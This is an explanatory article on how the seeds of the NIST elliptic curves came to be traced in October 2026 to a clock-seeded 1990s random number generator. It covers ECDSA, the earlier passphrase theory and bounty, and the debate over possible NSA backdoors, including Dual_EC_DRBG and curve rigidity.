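# How Claude traced the seeds of the NIST elliptic curves (October 2026)

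## Elliptic curve standards and what a seed does

On 16 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that Claude, its AI model, had found out where five numbers in an American cryptographic standard came from. They are the seeds of the elliptic curves that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2000. Each seed is a 160-bit string from which anyone can derive one coefficient of its curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) had provided the seeds without explanation, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). An internal research version of Claude needed less than half an hour to trace them, as Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. The seeds were the output of an ordinary 1990s random number generator, started from a computer's clock. Valsorda, a cryptography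 engineer who had offered a prize for the answer three years earlier, confirmed it by writing his own version of the method, as he describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

### Signatures, curves and keys

A digital signature is a number attached to a message that lets the recipient check who sent it and whether anyone has altered it. The signer produces it with a private key, which stays secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (FIPS 186-2, 2000) lists email, funds transfer and software distribution among the uses of digital signatures.

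Messages vary in length, but the arithmetic of signing requires a number of fixed size, so the signer first puts the message through a hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, a tiny change in the input gives an unrelated output, and nobody should be able to work back from an output to an input that produces it. The hash function in the 2000 standard is SHA-1, whose output is 160 bits long. For the input "abc", the output in base 16 is A9993E36 4706816A BA3E2571 7850C26C 9CD0D89D.

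The Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA) is one way to do the signing. Johnson, Menezes and Vanstone write in *The Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA)* that Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller invented elliptic curve cryptography in 1985, and that Scott Vanstone proposed ECDSA in 1992. The American National Standards Institute accepted it in 1999 as the banking standard ANSI X9.62, and NIST accepted it in 2000.

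The curves in question all have the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

where p is a large prime and "mod p" means that only remainders after division by p count. Both x and y are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, so the "curve" is really a finite scatter of points, together with one extra point "at infinity" that plays the part of zero. A short formula adds any two points and gives a third. The coefficient b distinguishes one such curve from another over the same prime.

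Johnson and colleagues work through a small example with slightly different coefficients, y² = x³ + x + 4 modulo 23, which has 29 points. Starting from G = (0, 2), repeatedly adding G gives 2G = (13, 12), 3G = (11, 9), 4G = (1, 12), 5G = (7, 20), and so on through every point of the curve, ending with 29G, the point at infinity. In ECDSA, G is fixed and called the base point. A user's private key is a secret number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG.

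Computing Q from d is fast even when d has dozens of digits, because repeated doubling reaches enormous multiples in a few hundred steps. Computing d from Q is the discrete logarithm problem, and the scheme's security depends on that problem being hard. On the toy curve, anyone can find by trial that the point (18, 9) is the fourteenth multiple of G. On a curve of practical size, the best published method for ordinary computers that works on curves in general takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of points. For a 256-bit curve, that is about 2¹²⁸ steps, far too many to carry out.

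The number of points on a curve is its order. A theorem of Hasse puts the order within 2√p of p + 1, so it is always about as large as the prime p. For P-256, the best known of the NIST curves, the prime and the order are 78-digit numbers that share their first 37 digits. The exact value also matters for security. If the order were a product of small primes, an attacker could use Pohlig and Hellman's method to solve the discrete logarithm problem separately for each factor and combine the results. A prime order rules this out. Johnson and colleagues also warn against two rarer kinds of curve with known shortcuts: those whose order equals p, and those whose order has a large prime factor that divides pᵏ − 1 for some small k.

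To sign a message, the signer picks a fresh secret number k, computes the point kG, and takes its x-coordinate modulo n as r, where n is the order of the curve. The second half of the signature is s = (e + dr)/k modulo n, where e is the hash of the message. A verifier who has r, s, the message and the public key Q computes (e/s)G + (r/s)Q. Since Q = dG, this sum equals kG if the signature is genuine, and its x-coordinate then matches r.

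These formulas don't use a seed. Software that signs or verifies needs p, b, G and n, and everyone who uses the same standard curve shares all four, so the origin of b matters to all of them. Cook (2026) writes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that, as far as anyone knows, nearly every value of b gives a secure curve, but someone could in principle engineer one that weakens the encryption.

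### The five P-curves

NIST published the standard on 27 January 2000. An appendix, dated July 1999, recommends fifteen curves for federal government use. Five of them, the P-curves, use prime fields, where the arithmetic works modulo a prime. The other ten use binary fields, where the arithmetic works on bit strings. Five of these, the B-curves, have published seeds. The remaining five are special curves that NIST included for speed, and they have no seeds.

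| Curve | Prime p | Matching length of an ordinary secret key | Published seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 2¹⁹² − 2⁶⁴ − 1 | 80 bits | 3045AE6F C8422F64 ED579528 D38120EA E12196D5 |
| P-224 | 2²²⁴ − 2⁹⁶ + 1 | 112 bits | BD713447 99D5C7FC DC45B59F A3B9AB8F 6A948BC5 |
| P-256 | 2²⁵⁶ − 2²²⁴ + 2¹⁹² + 2⁹⁶ − 1 | 128 bits | C49D3608 86E70493 6A6678E1 139D26B7 819F7E90 |
| P-384 | 2³⁸⁴ − 2¹²⁸ − 2⁹⁶ + 2³² − 1 | 192 bits | A335926A A319A27A 1D00896A 6773A482 7ACDAC73 |
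| P-521 | 2⁵²¹ − 1 | 256 bits | D09E8800 291CB853 96CC6717 393284AA A0DA64BA |

Most of the values in the table have an evident reason; only those in the last column come with none. The primes are sums and differences of a few powers of two because computers can quickly compute remainders on division by such numbers. (P-521 uses the prime 2⁵²¹ − 1, so its name is not a misprint for P-512.) NIST also gives speed as its reason for using −3 as the coefficient of x.

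P-192 and P-256 are older than the federal standard and had already appeared among the example curves of ANSI X9.62, as Valsorda notes in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*. P-256 and P-384 matter most in practice. The NSA's *Suite B Implementer’s Guide to FIPS 186-3 (ECDSA)* (2010) names them as the two curves of Suite B, the agency's set of algorithms for government products. Much of the web also proves its identity to browsers with ECDSA certificates that use these two curves. NIST has revised the signature standard several times since 2000. Since February 2023 the recommended curves have been in a separate document, *Discrete Logarithm-based Cryptography* (2023), which adds newer designs and keeps the earlier prime-field and binary-field curves.

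### From a seed to a curve

NIST took its method for generating curves from ANSI X9.62. For P-256 it runs as follows.

1. Choose an arbitrary 160-bit string as the seed. The published one is C49D3608 86E70493 6A6678E1 139D26B7 819F7E90.
2. Hash the seed with SHA-1 and keep the last 95 bits. One hash is too short for a 256-bit curve, so add 1 to the seed (its last digits are now 7E91), hash that too, and append all 160 bits of the result. Together the 255 bits make a number c. For P-256 it begins 7EFBA166 and ends 0104FA0D. The larger curves need more hashes, four in the case of P-521.
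3. Go back to the start if c is zero or if 4c + 27 is a multiple of p, since the equation would then fail to define an elliptic curve.
4. Find a coefficient b for which b²c ≡ −27 (mod p), that is, for which b²c and −27 leave the same remainder.
5. Count the points on the curve y² = x³ − 3x + b. If the order is not a prime, return to step 1 with another seed.

The fourth step applies the general rule b²c ≡ a³, where a is the coefficient of x, with a = −3, so a³ is −27. The rule relates c to both a³ and b² because many pairs (a, b) describe essentially the same curve in different coordinates. Johnson and colleagues show that a given c leaves only two curves that really differ, so NIST could set a to −3 for speed without gaining a wide choice of curves. With a fixed, the equation has either two solutions, b and −b, or none.

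Counting the points was the laborious part. In 1985 René Schoof found the first algorithm whose running time did not grow exponentially with the number of digits in the prime, but it was still slow at the sizes cryptographers wanted. With later refinements by Elkies and Atkin, a workstation around the turn of the century could generate a suitable curve in a few hours. Valsorda writes that off-the-shelf software now does such calculations in minutes, though in 1997 they were close to the state of the art.

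Most seeds fail. When he announced his prize, Valsorda estimated that about one hash in 192 would succeed for the smallest of the five curves and one in 521 for the largest, based on how rare primes are among numbers of that size. The true rate is probably lower, because the equation in step 4 has no solution for about half of all values of c. Whoever made these curves had to try hundreds or thousands of seeds to find one that worked, and the standard records only the seed that did.

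### What "verifiably random" guarantees

ANSI X9.62 describes curves made in this way as "verifiably random", and FIPS 186-2 has a page of instructions for verifying them. To check P-256, a verifier repeats the hashing in step 2 on the published seed to get c, then multiplies c by the square of the published b. If the product leaves the same remainder as −27 when divided by p, then b comes from that seed. The check takes a few lines of code and doesn't require trusting NIST. With more effort, anyone can also count the points and confirm that the order is prime.

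Nobody knows how to run SHA-1 backwards, so a designer who had a particular weak b in mind could not have computed a seed to produce it. Johnson and colleagues say the method is meant to give some assurance that whoever generated the curve did not deliberately make it weak in order to recover users' private keys later. They add that if mathematicians some day discover a new and very rare kind of weak curve, a curve drawn at random is most unlikely to be one.

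That second argument needs the seed to be a random draw, and the check cannot establish that. It shows only that b follows from the seed, up to the choice between b and −b. The procedure describes the seed only as "arbitrary". A string from a dice roll, the hash of a sentence and the best of a billion strings that someone had tried in private would all pass, and a reader could not tell from the published page which had been used. The name "verifiably random" is rather generous, because anyone can verify the derivation, but the randomness depends on the seed's provenance, meaning the account of where it came from. The standard gave no such account for the NIST curves.

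The guarantee does not cover the base point either, because the seed does not determine it. NIST supplied a "sample" base point for each curve and said that any point of the right order would serve and that users might want to generate their own.

### Generators and clocks

The loop may need thousands of arbitrary strings for step 1, too many for a programmer to type by hand. The obvious tool is a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns a starting value into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The generator computes each number from its current state, so the same starting value always produces the same sequence. Programmers usually call this starting value a seed too, so it is easy to confuse with the 160-bit seed of a curve.

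This repeatability makes simple generators a bad source of private keys, since anyone who guesses the starting value can recompute everything that follows. Secrecy hardly matters for curve seeds, which the designer will publish anyway.

The generator still needs a starting value that changes from one run to the next, and programmers have long taken it from the computer's clock. Unix systems keep time by counting whole seconds since the start of 1970, and this count is called a Unix timestamp. The timestamp 871696354 stands for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. When Valsorda started the generator from that number and split its output into 20-byte strings, the 1,842nd string was the seed of P-256.

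## What was believed about the seeds before October 2026

FIPS 186-2 gives no provenance for the seeds, so anyone who wanted one had to ask the few people involved. Alfred Menezes, the main author of ANSI X9.62, says that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, gave him the seeds in autumn 1997. Solinas named a colleague, Bob Reiter, as the programmer. Nobody has produced a document from the time that describes how the agency made the seeds, and the recollections we have date from 2014 or later. These recollections gave rise to a story, widely circulated by 2023, that the seeds were hashes of a joke about a pay rise.

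### The NSA's offer

*A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) explains how the NSA came to supply curves to the banking committee that wrote ANSI X9.62. In 1997 the public learned of the shortcut for curves whose order equals p, and the people drafting standards wondered what other weak kinds might be found. As a precaution, the committee decided to include some randomly generated curves. Counting the points on such curves was still a lot of work, and an NSA representative on the committee offered to provide suitable ones.

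Koblitz and Menezes don't name the representative and write only that NSA mathematicians generated the curves "around 1997". Menezes co-wrote the article, so it and his statement about Solinas count as a single source. He is a good source on the handover because he received the seeds himself, but he depended on the NSA, like everyone else, for how it had picked them.

Solinas was qualified for the work. At the Crypto conference in 1997, he gave what Koblitz and Menezes call the first paper that an NSA member presented publicly at a major cryptography conference. It described a faster way to calculate on a special family of binary curves that includes the five NIST curves without seeds.

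In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had put a backdoor into a different standard. That month, in a post titled *Seed values for NIST curves*, Nemo asked a cryptography mailing list who had chosen the seeds and how that person claimed to have chosen them.

### "Greetings from evil Jerry"

The following year, Solinas gave his answer privately to Daniel Bernstein, one of the curves' best-known critics and the designer of a competing curve called Curve25519. Bernstein had just put online the first version of *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015), which he wrote with colleagues. The paper works out what a dishonest authority would have to do to get the public to accept a weak curve. In it, two users, Alice and Bob, rely on a central authority called Jerry, who generates a curve along with supporting data that make people willing to accept it. The paper gives the NIST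 seeds as an example of such data.

On 23 July 2014 Solinas wrote to Bernstein under the subject line "Greetings from evil Jerry". He said he had enjoyed the paper and could now cross "become an evil Internet meme" off his bucket list. Bernstein and Lange published the exchange in *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* (2024), after Solinas had died.

According to Solinas, the NSA had "built all the seeds via hashing (SHA-1, I think)" from a humorous message, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" or "Bob and Jerry rule". One message had to yield many candidate seeds, and he believed that the program had attached a counter to the text so that each number gave a new hash. A longer extract, which Anthropic quotes, mentions Reiter, who "actually wrote the code" but did not remember the details either. They had not been able to find archives. Solinas told Bernstein that they could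 prove their innocence by disclosing the details, if they could remember them.

Solinas's account was the best testimony anyone had about the method. It was credible because he had been there and because it was awkward for the NSA. As Bernstein and Lange point out, it contradicts the claim that the curves were verifiably random, since readers take "random" to mean a uniform and independent draw, not a joke with a number attached. If Solinas had been inventing a cover story, he would probably have stayed closer to the official description.

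But Solinas was writing 17 years later, about a program that by his own account someone else had written. He qualified nearly every technical detail with "I think" or "I believe". Reiter would have been the better witness, but Solinas reported only that Reiter had forgotten.

Bernstein and Lange tested the story by hashing many messages of the kind Solinas had described. After a while they "gave up and moved the computers to more productive projects".

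They also doubted that finding the original messages would have cleared the NSA. Even a simple request for money can be worded in many ways. "Bob" could be "Robert Reiter" or "Robert W. Reiter, Jr.", and an office of 20 people allows 1,330 choices of two or three names. The raise could be a bonus, and it could be big, giant or enormous. The counter could come before or after the sentence, in decimal or in base 16. The options that Bernstein and Lange list give well over a billion messages, all of which would look innocent afterwards. If the NSA had known a weakness that affects one curve in a billion, it could have tried messages until one produced such a curve.

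### Weis's inquiry

Steve Weis, later one of the ten people at Anthropic who claimed the prize for the seeds, began looking into their origin as an amateur. He interviewed people who had been close to the standards and filed freedom-of-information requests with NIST and the NSA. On 23 September 2019, NIST replied by letter that it "has no documents that are responsive". In *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*, Weis wrote back to ask whether NIST really had no record of how it had chosen its own recommended curves, which it had published again in 2013. His request to the NSA did not reveal the method either.

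The seeds came from the NSA, so NIST's file may be empty because NIST never had anything to put in it. Its reply is therefore weak evidence about whether the joke existed.

Weis's findings, published in 2023, made a second version of the story well known. Valsorda quotes it from someone who heard it from Solinas. In this version, the seed was something like the SHA-1 hash of "Jerry deserves a raise." Solinas lost the exact wording when his machine "was replaced or upgraded". When the controversy began, he tried every similar phrase he could think of, but none matched.

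This account and the 2014 email both include SHA-1, a joke and a raise, but both come from Solinas, so the similarities show only that he told much the same story more than once. They differ on who did the work. According to the email, Reiter wrote the code, but the other version does not mention Reiter. The failed attempts deserved more attention than they got. Solinas could not reproduce a seed from the joke he remembered, so he might have had the wording or the method wrong, but nearly everyone assumed it was the wording.

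Weis had one piece of evidence that didn't depend on anybody's memory. Some of the other seeds in ANSI X9.62 contain the bytes 4D 69 6E 67 68 75 61 51 75, which spell "MinghuaQu" in ASCII. Minghua Qu was a mathematician who had worked with Menezes and Scott Vanstone on another elliptic curve scheme. Somebody involved with the standard had evidently put a private joke in these seeds, which makes it more plausible that the NSA did something similar, but it is no evidence about the NSA's own seeds. The seeds of the P-curves contain no legible text, and a hashed joke would look exactly like random bytes.

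### The bounty of October 2023

Weis's article prompted Valsorda to announce a bounty in October 2023 for the "pre-seeds" of the five P-curves, the inputs that were supposed to have been hashed to produce the seeds. The bounty started at $8,192, and he soon raised it to $12,288, with eleven other people contributing. The prize would triple to $36,864 if the winner gave it to charity.

Half the money would go to the first person to send him at least one pre-seed, and half to the first to send all five. His mail server's time stamps would decide who was first. The offer would lapse if the answer became public some other way. He didn't mind how anyone found the answer, and suggested brute force, clever guessing, searching an old backup from a job at NIST, or tracking down NSA employees.

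He addressed the challenge to password crackers. They routinely recover a forgotten phrase from its hash by trying enormous numbers of guesses, and SHA-1 is very fast to compute. His advice was to try English sentences that mention Solinas and possibly someone else, probably with a counter. From his estimate of how often a hash gives a usable curve, he worked out that the counter had a 99% chance of being below 1,175 for P-256 and below 2,400 for P-521. (If usable hashes are rarer than he estimated, as they probably are, these limits are too low.)

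The other details were unknown. The sentence might end with a full stop or a new line, and the counter might be in decimal or binary. The programmer might also have hashed the sentence only once and then kept adding 1 to the result. To cover that case, Valsorda counted down from the published seeds and posted a list of about 12,000 hashes to attack. He also recommended trying the seeds of the other ANSI curves and of the B-curves, though he offered no money for them.

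He warned that human memory is "notoriously fallible" and that some details in the second-hand recollections could be wrong. The alternatives he offered differed only in those details, and in all of them the seeds were still derived from a sentence.

### Looking for a sentence

As other people repeated the story of the bounty, they hedged it less. The security writer Bruce Schneier kept the word "rumor" in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023). But on the news site Slashdot, mejustme wrote in *$12K bounty to find the lost seeds to 5 NIST elliptic curves* that Solinas "thinks he used something similar to" the phrase about deserving a raise. This presented another person's recollection as a hint from Solinas himself, who had died months before the bounty began. Members of the community around the cryptocurrency Ethereum started a drive to add to the prize. Their post, *Supercharging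 the NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds Bounty*, described its aim as finding the input that hashes to the seed of P-256, given the "major hint" in Valsorda's announcement.

When Weis appeared on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever in 2023, one of the speakers predicted that "nobody serious" would go on worrying about where the seeds came from once somebody found an intelligible English string behind them. Bernstein and Lange thought such a string would prove nothing. Valsorda conceded that an English sentence would not be a complete guarantee, but thought it would help settle the argument.

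People searching for the phrase could not learn from a failed guess, because the hash of a nearly correct phrase looks no closer to the seed than the hash of nonsense. Somebody who had tried a billion sentences about Solinas's salary could not tell whether the right one differed by a comma or had never existed. It was therefore easy to blame each failure on the wording and try more sentences. By August 2024 Bernstein and Lange had heard of further attempts, none of them apparently successful. The search that succeeded began in October 2026, when an Anthropic employee gave Claude the problem without mentioning the passphrase theory, as Faridi reports.

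### What the witnesses got right

There was no sentence, and the first hashing took place when the published procedure turned the generator's output into curves. Valsorda wrote, "Turns out memory can play tricks on everyone". Solinas may have been remembering real steps but placing them at the wrong stage. The procedure in ANSI X9.62 does apply SHA-1 to each seed, then adds 1 to the seed and hashes again, which is a kind of counter. By 2014, someone who had worked with it in 1997 could easily have misremembered both steps as part of making the seed. This explanation is a guess, and it doesn't account for the joke.

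A clock reading can't show who was at the keyboard, so the roles of Solinas and Reiter still rest on what Solinas said. The finding does not contradict him, and Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, still credits the seeds to two NSA engineers.

The witnesses were right about the year. When Valsorda reran the generator, the starting times for P-192, P-256, P-384 and P-521 all fell between 18 May and 30 August 1997. These dates fit Menezes's memory especially well. The runs for P-192 and P-256, the two P-curves in his standard, ANSI X9.62, started in May and August, early enough for Solinas to hand over the seeds that autumn. Only the run for P-224, which was not in the standard, started too late, on 3 April 1998.

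## Why unexplained seeds suggested a backdoor

A backdoor is a weakness that someone deliberately puts into a standard and knows how to exploit. People suspected one in the NIST curves almost as soon as the curves appeared. In a 1999 posting quoted by Bernstein and Lange, the cryptographer Michael Scott argued that hashing a seed gave little protection. If one curve in a million had a flaw that only the people choosing the curves knew about, they could generate a million random seeds, pick one that led to a flawed curve, and get everyone to use it. Scott asked whether those people wanted to be distrusted, and said he would have taken the coefficients from the digits of π.

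Written out in full, Scott's scenario has four premises.

1. In 1997 the NSA knew a weak class, meaning a set of curves that it could break and others could not.
2. It could try many seeds in private and publish one whose hash gave a curve in that class.
3. The class was large enough for the NSA to hit it in that many tries.
4. Nobody outside the agency has found the class since.

If all four are true, P-256 could pass every public check and still be a curve that the NSA can break. This is why the checks in the standard could not rule out that the NSA had chosen such a curve, but it is not evidence that the agency did.

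### What the NSA might have known

The NSA had been ahead of public researchers before. In 1993 it proposed a hash function called SHA, and two years later it changed the function slightly without giving a reason. The amended version is SHA-1, which turns the seeds into curves. Researchers later found a fast attack that works on the original but not on SHA-1. Koblitz and Menezes think the agency had probably already discovered the attack and changed SHA because of it. So it is believable that the NSA also knew something about elliptic curves that others did not. With SHA, though, it used its knowledge to strengthen a standard, and public researchers caught up in about ten years.

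Koblitz and Menezes doubt that the NSA had such a lead in elliptic curves. They point out that journalists and experts who have seen the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 have reported no sign that the agency was better than outsiders at computing discrete logarithms. This is only mild evidence, because the agency would guard such an ability more closely than almost anything else.

Koblitz and Menezes also ask why the NSA would have wanted a weak curve. In 2005 the agency put P-256 and P-384 into Suite B, which the US government could use for information up to Top Secret. If Russian or Chinese mathematicians had found the same weakness, American secrets would have been exposed. The curves came from the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, and Koblitz and Menezes know of no evidence that its leaders in the 1990s undermined any standard. Nearly all the misconduct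 that Snowden revealed dates from after 2001, when power within the agency shifted to the side that breaks codes. Koblitz and Menezes call it "ahistorical" to project that behaviour back into the 1990s.

This part of their case is the hardest to check. They acknowledge that the article is not an academic paper and that some of their sources wanted to remain anonymous.

### How many seeds a search needs

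If a share ε of all usable curves is weak, the chance of finding at least one weak curve in N tries is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. As a rule of thumb, N tries can find a weak curve if about one curve in N is weak. With Scott's figure of one weak curve in a million, the chance of success would be 0.1% after a thousand tries, 63% after a million, and 95% after three million.

Only seeds that give a usable curve count as tries here. Koblitz and Menezes estimate that about one 256-bit curve in 256 has a prime order, so a million usable curves would take roughly 256 million seeds. There are 2¹⁶⁰ seeds, so the NSA could not run out of them. The obstacle was counting the points on each curve, which Koblitz and Menezes say was "still a formidable challenge" in 1997.

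Bernstein and Lange think this overstates the difficulty. They cite a 1998 program that went through 3,569 curves over a slightly smaller field in 52 hours on a single 300 MHz PC, or about 52 seconds per curve. It gave up early on unpromising curves and found 16 with a prime order. The table applies the program's speed to three possible weak classes, using Koblitz and Menezes's estimates for a 256-bit prime.

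| Share of prime-order curves that are weak | Seeds to try | Time on one such PC | Curves in the weak class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2²⁰ (about a million) | 2²⁸ | about 450 years | 2²²⁹ |
| 1 in 2³⁰ (about a billion) | 2³⁸ | about 460,000 years | 2²¹⁹ |
| 1 in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 2⁴⁸ | about 470 million years | 2²⁰⁹ |

A thousand PCs would have finished the search in the first row in less than six months, and the NSA could easily have afforded them. The second row would have taken half a million PCs most of a year. Ordinary computers running that program could not feasibly have finished the third, though the agency may have had better programs and special hardware. The NSA could certainly have done what Scott described if it knew of a common enough weakness.

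### Would anyone have noticed such a class?

The last column of the table is the heart of Koblitz and Menezes's reply. They work through the case in the bottom row, which is generous to the suspicion because it credits the NSA with an enormous search. For a fixed 256-bit prime there are roughly 2²⁵⁷ curves that really differ. About one in 2⁸ has a prime order, and the NSA can break one in 2⁴⁰ of those, so the weak class contains

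2²⁵⁷ × 2⁻⁸ × 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2²⁰⁹ curves.

A smaller search would have needed an even larger class of weak curves. Koblitz and Menezes find it "highly unlikely" that such a large class could have gone unnoticed by academic researchers from 1997 on. They add that nobody has discovered any new class of weak curves over prime fields in that time.

Bernstein and Lange don't see why the size of the class matters. They write that researchers find weak curves by studying possible attacks, "not by Geiger counters". A researcher who picks a curve at random from a weak class will notice nothing unusual unless he already knows the attack. They also question how hard people have been looking for such attacks. Mathematicians with the right knowledge are mostly busy with other topics, so a new attack on elliptic curves would probably appear only as a by-product of that work.

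A class of weak curves does not become easier to find just because it is large, but the known weaknesses still count against the suspicion because they are extremely rare among prime-order curves. The shortcut that became public in 1997 applies only when a curve's order equals p, and Koblitz and Menezes put the number of primes that could be the order of a curve over the P-256 field at about 2¹²². A search through seeds would not hit that one value by chance. The more common weak curves, whose orders split into small primes, fail the prime-order test. A weakness that affected one prime-order curve in a million, or even in a trillion, would therefore be unlike any that researchers have found over prime fields. One could still exist, but the NSA would have had to discover a new kind of weakness.

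### The 2017 technique

In September 2017 Bernstein and Lange told Koblitz and Menezes about a way to exploit a much smaller weak class. Koblitz and Menezes added it to their article as a remark, which appears in the May 2018 version.

The technique uses isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another that respect the addition of points. Two curves over the same prime field have an isogeny between them exactly when they have the same order. Anyone who knows an isogeny that is quick to compute can use it to move a discrete logarithm problem from one curve to the other and solve it where it is easier. The NSA could therefore have searched for a seed whose curve had such an isogeny to a weak curve, without needing the seed to produce a weak curve directly.

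In the remark's scenario, the NSA knows at least 2⁶¹ weak curves of prime order over the P-256 field. It generates curves, half from hashed seeds and half from its weak class, until one from each half have the same prime order. This takes about 2⁷⁰ curves. It then takes a random walk from each of the two curves, moving by isogenies through other curves of that order, until the walks meet. The joined paths link the curve from the hashed seed, which is the one published, to the weak one. Valsorda summarises the technique as using 70 bits of freedom, meaning that the designer could choose among 2⁷⁰ outcomes, to target a class of 2⁶¹ weak curves.

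Koblitz and Menezes conceded that the criticism was "valid" and that they had overstated the technical difficulty of making a weak NIST curve. A class of 2⁶¹ weak curves is far smaller than one of 2²⁰⁹, so it would be much less surprising if everyone outside the NSA had missed it. They still rejected the scenario because, by their rough calculation, the technique needs at least 2⁸⁶ bit operations, which "almost certainly was beyond the NSA's capacity in 1997", and P-384 would have needed even more. They also strongly doubted that the agency knew of even 2⁶¹ weak curves that academics had not found.

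Bernstein and Lange answered the point about cost in 2024. They estimate from the specifications of the 266 MHz Pentium II, which went on sale in May 1997, that about half a million of these chips could have carried out 2⁸⁶ bit operations in a year. Intel was shipping close to 100 million chips a year at the time. Half a million would have cost a few hundred million dollars, about a tenth of the NSA's annual budget as outsiders estimated it.

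That makes "almost certainly" look too strong for 2⁸⁶ operations. But Koblitz and Menezes gave this number as a minimum, and the search could have taken many more. For 2⁷⁰ curves, 2⁸⁶ operations is about 65,000 bit operations per curve, which by Bernstein and Lange's own figures is enough for fewer than four multiplications of 64-bit numbers. Counting points takes far more work than that, even with the shortcuts they suggest, though they expect that closer attention to the details would reduce the total. They also note that the NSA might have had only a few months to respond to the committee. The NSA would have been spending a very large sum on one curve in a banking standard whose success nobody could foresee.

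Despite these doubts, the technique showed that Koblitz and Menezes's argument from size was not conclusive. After 2017 the case against a backdoor depended more on beliefs about the NSA's budget and mathematicians. It also depended on how freely the seeds could have been chosen. The technique requires enormous freedom, and Valsorda estimates that the recipe Claude found allows barely 30 bits.

### The precedent of Dual_EC_DRBG

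Much of the distrust came from the discovery that the NSA had put a backdoor into another NIST standard based on elliptic curves, and had nothing to do with the size of weak classes. That standard was Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, a pseudorandom number generator that NIST standardised in June 2006. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen trace its history in *Dual EC* (2015).

The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a curve such as P-256. At each step it holds a secret number s. It publishes most of the x-coordinate of sQ as its output and keeps the x-coordinate of sP as its next secret number. Now suppose that whoever picked the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. From one output, that person can reconstruct sQ, after guessing the few missing bits, and multiply it by d:

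d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

This gives the next secret number, and therefore all later outputs. If a program reveals one output and makes an encryption key from the next, someone who knows d can compute the key. Anyone else would have to find d from P and Q, which means solving a discrete logarithm problem on a full-sized curve.

In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He wrote that Q could also have been generated so that nobody had such a key, but that the NSA "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the possible backdoor at the Crypto conference. NIST kept the generator in its standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret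 numbers.

In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm the backdoor in Dual EC. That December Reuters reported that the agency had paid the company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default generator in one of its products.

The NIST curves uncomfortably resembled Dual EC, because in both cases the NSA had supplied unexplained numbers for an elliptic curve standard and NIST had published them. In September 2013 Schneier advised people to prefer systems without elliptic curves and wrote, "I no longer trust the constants." Koblitz and Menezes saw no noticeable decline in the use of elliptic curves, and they point out that Dual EC is the only standardised elliptic curve scheme with a known way to insert a backdoor.

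Valsorda goes further and finds the precedent reassuring. The Dual EC backdoor was what the NSA calls NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". It depended on a secret key, and without that key the generator was as hard to predict as if its points had been chosen honestly. A weak curve has no such key, since its seed is only the input to a hash, and anyone who discovers the weakness can exploit it. An agency that also has to protect its own government's messages would have good reason to prefer a backdoor like Dual EC's to a weak curve.

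The contrast is convincing for a plain search through seeds, but less so for the 2017 technique, because the link between the published curve and the weak one could serve as a secret. Bernstein and Lange say the technique covers weaknesses with a "back-door key", so in theory a NIST curve could also have had a NOBUS backdoor. Nobody has shown how to make a class of weak curves with such keys.

Valsorda also argues that Dual EC "immediately stuck out like a sore thumb" and that the NSA had to pay to get it into software, so the agency is "kinda bad at backdoors, not magical". Experts did spot the flaw within about a year of publication, but the backdoor did not fail, since dozens of commercial cryptographic libraries included the generator by 2013, as Bernstein and colleagues found from NIST's own lists. The case shows that in the 2000s the agency was willing to corrupt a standard and could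 get away with it for years, but it is weak evidence about whether the NSA knew of a weak class of curves in 1997.

### Rigidity

One way to keep a designer from searching through many inputs for a weak curve is to leave few inputs to try. Bernstein and Lange use the term "rigidity" for how little choice of parameters the stated design rules leave. They made it one of the criteria of SafeCurves, a website they launched in October 2013 to compare elliptic curves. Under a rigid process, a dishonest designer can succeed only if one of the few curves the rules allow happens to be weak, though rigidity does not prove that a curve is strong.

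SafeCurves' *Rigidity* sorts curves into four levels.

- **Fully rigid.** The designers explain the whole process. For Curve25519, Bernstein chose the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19 for speed because it is so close to a power of two. He then took 486662 as the coefficient because it was the smallest that met his stated requirements.
- **Somewhat rigid.** Some choices lack an explanation, but they give the designer little control. The Brainpool curves, published in 2005, are in this group. Their designers had called the unexplained NIST seeds a "major issue" and derived their own from the digits of π and e.
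- **Manipulatable.** The process has a large unexplained input, but the designer can't work backwards from a chosen curve to the input. Bernstein and Lange put the NIST curves here because of their seeds.
- **Trivially manipulatable.** The designer can publish any coefficient at all. The example is a curve from the French government that came with no explanation.

The hash separates the last two levels because it forces the designer to search. That search succeeds only if weak curves are fairly common or the designer can use something like the 2017 technique.

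Rigidity requires a designer to give reasons, but the designer can still choose which reasons to give. Bernstein, Lange and six colleagues investigated this problem in *How to manipulate curve standards*. The public had accepted sines in one hash function, square roots in another and cube roots in a third as "nothing up my sleeve" numbers, meaning constants too natural to have been chosen for a hidden purpose. The team asked how many curves a cheat could present with an equally innocent explanation. They allowed themselves 17 natural constants and their reciprocals, and varied details such as the hash function and the way of counting. This gave more than a billion possible curves in the style of Brainpool, or about 30 bits of freedom. They computed more than a million, including one based on the cosine of 1.

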